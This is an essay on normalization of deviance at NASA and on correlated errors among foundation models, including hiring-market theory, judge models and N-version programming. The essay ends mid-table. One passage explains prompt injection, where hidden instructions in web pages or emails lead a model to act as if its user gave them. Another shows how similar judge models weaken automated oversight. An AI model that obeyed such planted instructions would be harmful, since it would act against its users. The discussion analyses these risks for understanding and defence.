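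Groupthink explains the years before that night much less well. Janis had in mind a close-knit group, but the 34 people on the conference were in three places and worked for either a contractor or its customer. The earlier approvals had gone through several levels of formal review. Boisjoly, the strongest opponent of the launch, had also accepted the risk until then. He testified that laboratory tests of the rings were "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". If the engineers had been hiding doubts about every launch since 1981, Boisjoly is the person most likely to have said so afterwards. Vaughan points out that the same booster engineers had previously started a two-month delay, so they also knew how to stop a launch.

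By late 1985, though, some doubts had gone unspoken. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, had come to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, but he later admitted to the commission that he hadn't told the right people.

A secret ballot would help tell the two explanations apart. In the spring of 1984, the booster engineers would probably have voted to approve the next flight, because most of them believed the analysis. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers might well have voted to wait. The wider group's view is hard to establish, because the commission heard from only seven of the 15 working engineers on the conference, and all seven had opposed the launch.

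The silence at the end seems to have had more to do with rank than with friendship, although it is the part that looks most like groupthink. Boisjoly had already objected openly and believed that managers had the right to overrule him. Another engineer, quoted by Vaughan, regretted not doing more to stop the launch but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." Normalization of deviance explains why NASA expected to launch and why the engineers had to prove the danger, but they didn't object again because they deferred to managers.

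### Foam strikes and *Columbia*

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, killing its crew of seven. Foam had been breaking off fuel tanks and hitting shuttles for years. Vaughan recounts in *System Effects* that the program manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam at a press conference and doubted that it could have caused the accident. "We were comfortable with it," Dittemore said.

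The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the Columbia and Challenger accidents and found few differences in their organizational causes. As before Challenger, the damage varied from flight to flight but the shuttles kept coming home, and engineers came to treat foam strikes as routine. The board criticized NASA for relying on past success instead of running tests to find out why parts weren't performing as required.

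After *Challenger*, NASA replaced managers, tracked anomalies more carefully and created a new safety office. But the office never received the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had called for, and safety staff at each space center still got their funding from the activities they were meant to check. Budget cuts later shrank the safety staff again. Before the board published its report, many people at NASA were sure that *Columbia* had nothing in common with *Challenger* because the agency had changed so much.

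The board also blamed an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules, so Vaughan's claim that people conformed to the rules fits *Columbia* less well. The board's report was also not an independent test of her theory. Vaughan explains in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote one of the report's chapters. The finding about who paid the safety staff is more independent, since anyone could check it against NASA's budget.

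### The hindsight objection

Both investigations started from a disaster, a weakness that Aldag and Fuller also saw in research on groupthink. Once people know which part failed, they can easily find the memos that warned about it. But the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and more than 700 of its parts had the same criticality rating as the booster joint. Engineers accepted many anomalies that never hurt anyone, and the shuttle might never have flown if they had grounded it until they understood every one.

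Accepting a risk, then, doesn't prove that an organization has normalized deviance. It *should* relax a rule when it learns that a danger is smaller than it had thought. The trouble begins when it draws that lesson from evidence that would probably have looked the same if the danger were large. Safe flights are evidence of this kind. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have had a good chance of completing 24 flights without one:

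(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

Flights in warm weather also revealed little about what would happen in the cold.

NASA had stronger evidence than this before the accident, including the ring that burned to almost twice the calculated maximum. More came from tests in 1985, when Thiokol's engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to mimic the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. Thiokol sent Marshall these results in August 1985. That month, managers from both organizations told NASA headquarters that the seal problem was critical but that it was safe to keep flying. The hindsight objection is a good reason not to treat every accepted anomaly as a failure, but it's a weak defense of the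 decision to keep flying.

### Trusting AI because nothing has gone wrong

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's concept to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. He uses the term to describe organizations gradually coming to rely too heavily on the output of large language models (the foundation models behind chatbots), especially when agents act on that output.

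One of the dangers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and a model that reads the text follows them as though they came from its user. Cautious engineers would treat the model's output as untrustworthy and put a check between it and anything important. Suppose a company skips the check to save time and nothing bad happens. Skipping it is easier to justify the next time, and after a year few people remember why the check existed. The programmer Simon Willison shares this worry and asks in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes real economic harm. PointGuard AI repeats Rehberger's argument, though it sells AI security products and so has an interest in the warning.

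These writers offer an analogy with *Challenger*, not data showing that organizations check AI outputs less over time. The analogy is plausible, but it fits some organizations better than others. A bank that used to have a person review every AI-drafted letter, and now reviews one in twenty because no customer has complained, may be normalizing deviance. A start-up that never reviewed anything may be reckless, but Vaughan's concept doesn't describe it because it had no standard to depart from.

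AI users may be worse off than NASA was in two ways. NASA recovered nearly all of its boosters and could measure the burns after each flight, whereas an importer that gets a wrong answer about a customs rule may not find out until an inspector catches the mistake. A lack of known errors can therefore mean only that nobody has checked. Prompt injection also involves attackers, who can change their methods or wait for a more valuable target, so a year without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety than a successful launch in warm weather.

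To test the analogy, researchers would need records of how many outputs an organization's staff checked each month and how many errors they found. If checking fell much faster than the error rate, that would support Rehberger. If both fell together, the staff might just be learning that the model had improved. The records would have to cover more than one model, because firms that use the same model share its blind spots.

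## Can everyone be worse off for using a better model?

Suppose three reviewers check the same design for faults, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three instead rely on one AI model that misses 5% of faults, each reviewer misses half as many as before, but they all miss the same ones. So 5% of faults now get past all three, fifty times as many as before.

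A group can therefore do worse after every member has improved. The three reviewers are an extreme case, because the team needed only one of them to notice each fault. If the firm had read only one reviewer's report, the switch would have halved the faults it missed. Other groups average their estimates, take a vote or, as in a job market, make separate choices that affect one another.

### What correlation does to a crowd

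Take averaging. Suppose n people each estimate the cost of a repair. Their errors have variance s², a measure of how widely they spread, and average out to zero. The correlation r between any two people's errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the group's average is then

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding people shrinks (1 − r)/n toward zero, because their individual quirks cancel out. It does nothing to r, the part of the error that they share. Dividing s² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally good:

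n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 people, this is 100 when r is 0, 4.8 when r is 0.2, and 1.25 when r is 0.8. When r is 0.2, even a million people are equivalent to fewer than five independent people.

The same formula shows how accurate a shared model has to be to replace a crowd. To match the average of 100 independent people, its typical error would have to be a tenth of one person's. People lose less by switching to the model when their own errors are more correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, a typical error of 46% of one person's would be enough.

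The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a related result about voting in 1785. As *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers majority votes between two options. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that the voters judge independently. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow the same model, which is right 90% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time.

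A common cause can do more damage than that. Suppose 45% of questions are straightforward, and each voter gets 80% of them right. The other 55% contain a misleading clue, and each voter gets only 45% of those right. Overall, each voter is right about 61% of the time. But with a very large number of voters, the majority will be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so it will be right only about 45% of the time. The group does worse than its average member even though the voters didn't copy each other.

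### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that employers can lose by sharing a source of advice, even though nobody in a job market averages their judgments or counts their votes. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and both would value any given candidate equally. Neither firm knows the candidates' true values. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters' errors are independent, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

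A small example shows what can happen. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. For the recruiters, each such mistake makes a ranking 0.5 times as likely, and for the algorithm 0.46 times. The algorithm is then slightly better: it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a recruiter. These are the average values of the person a firm hires:

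| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms use it, and their hires average 61.8, although they would have averaged 62.1 if both firms had kept their recruiters.

The harm falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, without a fresh evaluation of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that needs to hire two people. Under some common assumptions, the committee should hire its favorite, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh, because the second ranking brings new information. A firm that adopts the algorithm also becomes more likely to take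 the best candidate before its rival can, and it has no reason to take the harm to its rival into account.

Kleinberg and Raghavan liken the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver sensibly chooses to use it. To prove the result in general, they find a level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. If both firms use the algorithm at that level, each does only as well as it would using a recruiter against the algorithm, which is worse than if both used recruiters. When the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, but they still end up worse off than if both had used recruiters.

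The losses in most of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another case, where candidates can be worth less than their wages, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. But they can construct much worse cases, in which the total goes from positive to negative.

The paradox also occurs only if the algorithm is good enough that both firms adopt it but not good enough to make up for the lost second opinion. It depends on how errors arise, too. Under the Plackett–Luce model, another standard description of noisy rankings, a firm does just as well with a shared algorithm as with an equally accurate independent one. With 15 candidates and one kind of noise, the firm hiring second does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate independent one. So the model shows that sharing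 a better algorithm *can* hurt, even without a sudden shock or breakdown. A firm would have trouble noticing the harm, since any internal test would correctly show that the algorithm beats the firm's recruiter.

### Many firms and many applicants

The effect can be far larger when there are many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs. Each firm estimates an applicant's value with some error and makes an offer to anyone whose estimate is above its cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best. In a monoculture, all firms use the same estimate of each applicant. In a polyculture, each firm makes its own estimate, with independent errors.

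Under polyculture, as the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exactly the best applicants, even if every firm's estimates are poor. An applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly, so only their highest estimate matters. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1 and each estimate can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. With 25 firms, 93% of applicants will have at least one firm overrate them by more than 0.4. Nearly everyone's highest estimate is therefore too high by about the same amount, and firms' hiring threshold rises to match. Ranking applicants by their highest estimates is then almost the same as ranking them by their true values. Under monoculture, each applicant gets one estimate, and adding firms doesn't correct its errors. With enough firms, independent evaluation selects better applicants even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any single firm.

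This result depends on very large errors being very rare. Specifically, the distribution of errors must have a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as the normal distribution does. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the result reverses when extreme errors are common enough. The highest of many estimates then mostly reflects which applicant happened to be wildly overestimated, and in the limit every applicant has the same chance of a place, whatever their ability. Firms would then do much better to share one imperfect algorithm. A firm that occasionally overrates an applicant badly may be closer to this case, but both papers are theoretical and neither measures real employers' errors.

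Applicants who receive offers tend to benefit from monoculture. Anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them, so in Peng and Garg's basic model everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, many successful applicants get a firm lower on their list. When Peng and Garg simulated markets in which applicants mostly wanted the same firms, fewer successful applicants got their first choice, but monoculture still gave them better matches on average.

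Some strong applicants are more likely to get the job they most want under monoculture than under polyculture. But one bad estimate under monoculture can leave them without a job, whereas under polyculture they are almost certain to get one somewhere.

Polyculture also favors people who apply widely, because each application is another chance at a lucky estimate. Under monoculture, extra applications don't improve anyone's odds. Peng and Garg note that American students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. If some people can afford many more applications than others, polyculture also loses some of its accuracy, because some applicants are chosen for applying more often rather than for merit.

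So a better shared model doesn't have to make *everyone* worse off. In this market, firms hire weaker applicants, but most of the people they hire get jobs they prefer.

### How independent are people without the model?

Both models of hiring compare a shared algorithm with firms whose errors are independent, and Hedden and Raghavan think this makes polyculture look better than it is. Hiring managers share a culture and its prejudices. They tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, so an applicant with an accent may be rejected by twenty firms whose managers have never met. Replacing the managers with twenty different algorithms might not help much if the algorithms use the same résumés and were trained on overlapping data.

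This is a strong reply, but how much it favors monoculture depends on how correlated hiring managers' errors are. If the correlation is 0.8, a hundred managers are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and a shared model that is even modestly better will beat them. At 0.2 they are equivalent to 4.8, so replacing them with one model still gives up a lot. Correlations among current AI models' errors have to be measured, because these theories can't supply them.

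### When firms can choose their advice

Hedden and Raghavan also object that Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must use the shared ranking with one in which no firm can, whereas real firms can choose. If all its competitors overlook the same good candidates, a firm can profit by looking elsewhere, and it may not need a different kind of tool to do so. In the hiring example in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), two firms screen applicants with AI agents, and if the agents examine different sources of information, their errors are independent.

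*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends the two-firm model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It shows that when firms choose their own sources, they together get at least half the value they would get from the best possible assignment of sources. This holds in any equilibrium, where no firm can get a better hire by changing its source alone.

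The proof compares the people hired in an equilibrium with the people the firms would hire under the best assignment. If at least half the value of that ideal group lies in people whom other firms have already hired by the time each firm's turn comes, the equilibrium contains half the value. Otherwise, more than half the value is still available when the firms' turns come, and they could expect to get at least that much by switching, each on its own, to the source it would use under the best assignment. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least that much in total.

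In the worst case, only two of a very large number of candidates are any good, and one is slightly better than the other. One source of rankings always puts the best candidate first and lists the rest at random. Another always puts both good candidates near the top, in random order. If every firm used the second source, firms would hire both good candidates. But every firm wants a chance at the best candidate, so they all use the first source. One firm hires that person, the others hire more or less at random, and the market loses nearly half the available value.

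The guarantee holds only if every source is at least as likely to rank the better of two candidates above the worse as the reverse, wherever it places the other candidates. A source biased against some applicants can break this rule. A mild bias weakens the guarantee. If the right order can be as little as 0.8 times as likely as the wrong one, the best assignment could be worth up to about 2.6 times as much as the equilibrium. If the bias has no limit, the possible loss grows with the number of firms.

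Hedden and Raghavan describe the possible harm as modest. That seems too mild for a rule that allows a market to lose half its value, although most cases should be far better than the worst one. The comparison also assumes that the available sources stay the same. If firms lay off their recruiters and small vendors close, the best possible assignment gets worse along with the equilibrium, and the ratio between them may not change.

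### Building one model out of many

Hedden and Raghavan's most interesting reply is that a monoculture can contain a polyculture. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision rule. In Peng and Garg's market, an ensemble could give each applicant the highest score that any of the separate algorithms gave them. Every firm would then use the same ranking, and as the number of algorithms in the ensemble grew, that ranking would pick out the best applicants, just as polyculture does.

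An ensemble can even do better, because taking the highest score is usually an inefficient way to combine estimates. Averaging works better if the errors are normally distributed. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating 1,000 candidates whose true values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate. Under polyculture, each firm saw its own estimate. Under ensemble monoculture, all firms saw the average of the separate estimates they would have seen under polyculture.

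The simulation ran 1,000 times for each of several numbers of firms, both with firms hiring in turn and with all firms filling ten jobs each at the same time. The ensemble always hired the best people, polyculture did nearly as well, and ordinary monoculture did worse. The separate firms had as much information between them as the ensemble did, but each used only its own part. With 25 firms, the ensemble's averaging cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1.

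The simulations assume independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible. If the errors had a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of estimates would still leave a typical error of at least about 0.22. That would narrow the lead that both the ensemble and polyculture have over ordinary monoculture.

They also doubt that anyone would build such an ensemble. Suppose one firm gives candidates a personality test and another studies their social media. A central vendor would have to do both for every candidate, and the second assessment may add too little to be worth its cost. If the independent judges are hiring managers, the vendor would have to consult all of them, which defeats the purpose of having an algorithm. Firms usually adopt a shared model so that they can stop paying for the separate judgments an ensemble needs.

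Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to a different objection, that firms sharing one ranking may never try the candidates it underrates and so never learn that the ranking was wrong. An ensemble doesn't automatically solve this problem.

### The person every employer rejects

Average hiring quality can hide what happens to individuals. In her abstract for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that different people usually make different mistakes, but someone who keeps being evaluated by the same model may be wrongly rejected again and again.

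Creel and Hellman (2022) develop the moral argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They think a single employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as the color of their shoelaces, usually does them no wrong, because nobody has a right to have employers pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of their race is wrong for other reasons.) But when many employers use the same arbitrary rule, someone who fails it loses access to a large part of working life. Excluding a person to that extent needs a justification, they argue, and an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't even help the employers.

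Machine learning can produce such rules by accident. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which the ambulance scanner stamped on its images. This worked because patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. A hiring algorithm could similarly learn to reject graduates of one college because the few in its training data were bad employees. An auditor checking for racial bias might not detect this rule.

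Hedden and Raghavan reply that the same number of people go without work either way, as in their example of 100 candidates for 90 jobs. The same is true in Peng and Garg's market, where monoculture lowers the bar for an offer and firms still fill every job. The reply is weaker where one person's success doesn't use up anyone else's opportunity. For example, if every film academy used the same ranking, one actor could win all the prizes.

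They also don't accept that monoculture must put whole social groups at greater risk. An applicant can miss out without ranking near the bottom of any list. If each firm has one vacancy and a different favorite, someone whom every firm ranks second will be jobless. A group could therefore be shut out under polyculture even if ninety algorithms seem far less likely to all be biased against it than one. Monoculture is more dangerous for groups if every available algorithm puts some group last. If none does, only polyculture could still shut out a whole group, by bad luck.

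Creel's answer, in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, depends on what counts as having a chance at a job. Many companies use algorithms to decide which applications a person will read, and Creel thinks applicants have had a chance only if a person reads their application. Applicants whom every firm screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan compare a rejected applicant to a team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance at the title when the season began. They also doubt that having a person read your application helps much if you don't get the job.

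The playoff comparison works well for a team that lost its games, but less well for someone ruled out by a stray pattern in the data before they applied. Peng and Garg's model supports Creel here more than the fixed number of jobs would suggest, because when its assumption about errors holds, monoculture leaves out more people who deserved a job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that good algorithms update their rankings as candidates gain experience, so a rejection needn't last. But the college on someone's résumé doesn't change, and if the algorithm has learned to penalize it, that person may be rejected every year. We would need hiring data to know whether this happens often to real applicants.

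Creel and Hellman propose a remedy with little downside for employers, which is to keep a collection of equally good algorithms and select one at random for each decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One algorithm picks nine of them and misses Juan, while another picks nine and misses Alice. Both make one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. But if every employer uses the same one, the applicant it misses never gets an interview. Random selection is also a kind of ensemble, but it spreads mistakes among people instead of reducing them by averaging. It makes most sense when several models are about equally good.

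Breaking up a dominant vendor might not be enough, because competing vendors may train on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) describes the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that when decision-makers share datasets or models, they will tend to give the same person the same outcome.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out how much protection extra models can give. If five models learn from five separate datasets, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant, the chance that all five do so is 0.001%. If they all learn from one dataset, the result depends on whether the errors come from random choices during training, which retraining with different choices can help with, or from gaps in the data. Suppose a certain kind of well-qualified applicant makes up one person in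 1,000. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then reject them all. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. An employer who buys from a second vendor gets no protection from such a gap if that vendor trained on the same records.

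## Do different foundation models make the same mistakes?

Foundation models from different companies get the same questions wrong more often than independent judges would, and they often pick the same wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models' similar origins and how much from questions that are hard for any model. Either way, a firm that uses one vendor's model to check another's will catch some errors, but far fewer than it would with an independent check.

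### Picking the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions and included commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

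Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. HELM questions have three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, random choices would match 12.7% of the time. The average pair matched 42.3% of the time, and every pair exceeded the random rate.

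Some of these matches are easy to explain. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is a version of the other that can also read images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A buyer who used one of those products to check the other would have had almost no independent second opinion.

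Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the matching rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. By their estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 13.5 points more often than two average models. So the best models from two different companies may make more similar errors than two mediocre models from one company.

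A third dataset was closer to real use. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For average models from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. That may overstate the overlap, because if a human rater was too harsh on one résumé, every model would seem too generous.

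The researchers then used the models' ratings to simulate hiring. Every firm was filling the same job and interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used one model, they would all reject the same 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview.

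The result shows that a market with many different models leaves far more applicants without an interview than independent choices would. It isn't evidence that a fifth of applicants were treated unfairly, because twenty perfectly accurate firms would also have turned away the same 75%.

In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and applicants chose among their offers. The results largely agreed with Peng and Garg's theory. When all firms used one model, the people who found jobs got ones they preferred, but the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired. Firms did best when each used the latest model from one of several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their better accuracy helped firms more than extra diversity would have.

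### When one model grades another

Overlapping errors matter a great deal when developers use one model to check another's work, as they now commonly do. If the judge model makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

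Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity to study this. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is the 9 points above chance divided by the 18 points possible, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option. A model that is 51% sure of an answer and one that is 49% sure of it are nearly identical, even if their final choices differ.

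Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, though they had scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across all nine judges, a model's grade rose with its similarity to the judge, even after the researchers adjusted for the model's real accuracy. Excluding a judge's own model family from the evaluation therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models.

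They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If that continues, automated checking could become less reliable just as people lose the ability to check the answers themselves.

### How much agreement should we expect by chance?

Nikhil Garg, who had worked on Kim's study, later challenged how researchers interpret such results. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, he, Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan argue that both measurements use a null model that leaves out question difficulty.

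Two unrelated models can seem strongly correlated just because they both fail the hard questions. Suppose each misses 5% of a test's 80 easy questions and 80% of its 20 hard ones. They will both miss about 13 questions (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.8²), compared with the four expected from their overall error rate of 20% (100 × 0.2²), and their errors will have a correlation of 0.56.

Item response theory, a method psychologists use to analyze exams, adds question difficulty to the null model. It gives each test-taker, here a foundation model, an ability score, and gives each question one score for difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. These scores predict how likely a model is to answer a question correctly. The analyst estimates the scores from the results, subtracts the predictions from those results, and checks whether two models still tend to fail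 together.

When Jo, Garg and Raghavan did this with the two leaderboards, the correlations shrank substantially. On HELM, some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. One could conclude that HELM's models are mostly independent and that the same questions are hard for them.

Another reading is possible because the analysis has no outside measure of difficulty. It counts a question as hard if many of the models missed it. If every model learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, the analysis will attribute their shared error to the question's difficulty. It also gives each answer option its own difficulty, so if most models choose the same wrong option, it treats that option as hard to reject.

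In a further experiment, the measured correlations depended on which models the researchers included. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, but correlations among them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. If all the models in a comparison make the same mistake, the question can simply look hard. Similarly, if a teacher taught a class something false, an exam question about it would look hard until students from another school answered it easily.

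They also proved that a flexible enough null model can account for any amount of agreement. With two models, we can divide questions into four kinds: those both get right, both get wrong, only the first gets right, and only the second gets right. Within each kind, neither model's results vary, so no correlation is left to explain. For m models, 2^m kinds of question are always enough. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement the null model should account for, because statistics alone can't settle that.

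The researchers reached different conclusions for the two datasets. They think HELM's models aren't varied enough to show whether monoculture exists there. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters, which matched who made the models more closely than which subjects the models were good at. The researchers concluded that these models show some monoculture.

The right null model also depends on what someone wants to know. A firm that wants a second opinion should care about the raw overlap in errors, since an error both models make goes uncaught whatever caused it. Difficulty matters when the firm chooses a remedy. A person might immediately spot a mistake on a question that is hard only for models trained on similar text, but another kind of judge may not help if the question is hard for everyone.

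Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided part of the circularity by using human labels to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, so Kohli treated their majority as the right answer and their disagreement as a sign of difficulty. On the main dataset, the models' majority was right 72% of the time. If the models had made errors independently, with the same accuracy at each level of difficulty, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the questions more finely.

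The formula for equivalent independent judges gives 2.2 for the nine models and between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on the three datasets. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human majority defined the right answer. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Still, the difficulty people had with these questions explains little of the models' overlap.

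### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate people each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output. Airbus used a two-program variant to control the wing flaps and slats of its A310. The approach should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

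*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program then ran on the same million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed.

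Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. In this experiment, difficulty was itself a shared cause of mistakes. Knowing the cause doesn't make a majority vote among the programs any more reliable.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The failures clustered in a few recurring bugs, many of which came from hard or ambiguous parts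 of the specification. An ambiguous instruction can mislead every vendor's model at once, but it is easier for a customer to fix the instruction than to fix the models.

Majority voting still reduced failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But if the three programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have averaged less than one failure.

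### Measurements on newer models

The models in Kim's and Goel's datasets mostly date from 2024 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or about 5%. Some of these failures may be grading errors, since the automatic grader could mark a correct answer wrong if it was in an unexpected form. But in a separate test, which Chen graded by running the code, all 18 models failed the same five of 63 programming problems.

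Multiple-choice tests can hide the fact that no model can solve a question, because with enough models, one of them will probably guess right. Chen asked models graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, every question got a right answer from at least one model, but without them, all the models missed the same ten of 79 questions.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models in a group will be wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they will all be wrong on 12.5% of questions. But if every question has either exactly one model wrong or all three wrong, with each of the four possible patterns equally common, the errors of any two models will still be uncorrelated, and all three will be wrong on 25% of questions. On the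 math problems, all 67 models failed together more than twice as often as Chen's best estimates from their pairwise correlations predicted.

The overlap also varies with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* reported in 2026 that Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.74 between versions of Claude and Gemini. A firm can't assume that two vendors whose models complement each other on one task will do so on another.

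### What a second vendor adds

Several recent studies compared models from the same family with models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model judges to check product labels for e-commerce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models assess true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. These are the average correlations between two models' errors:

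| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
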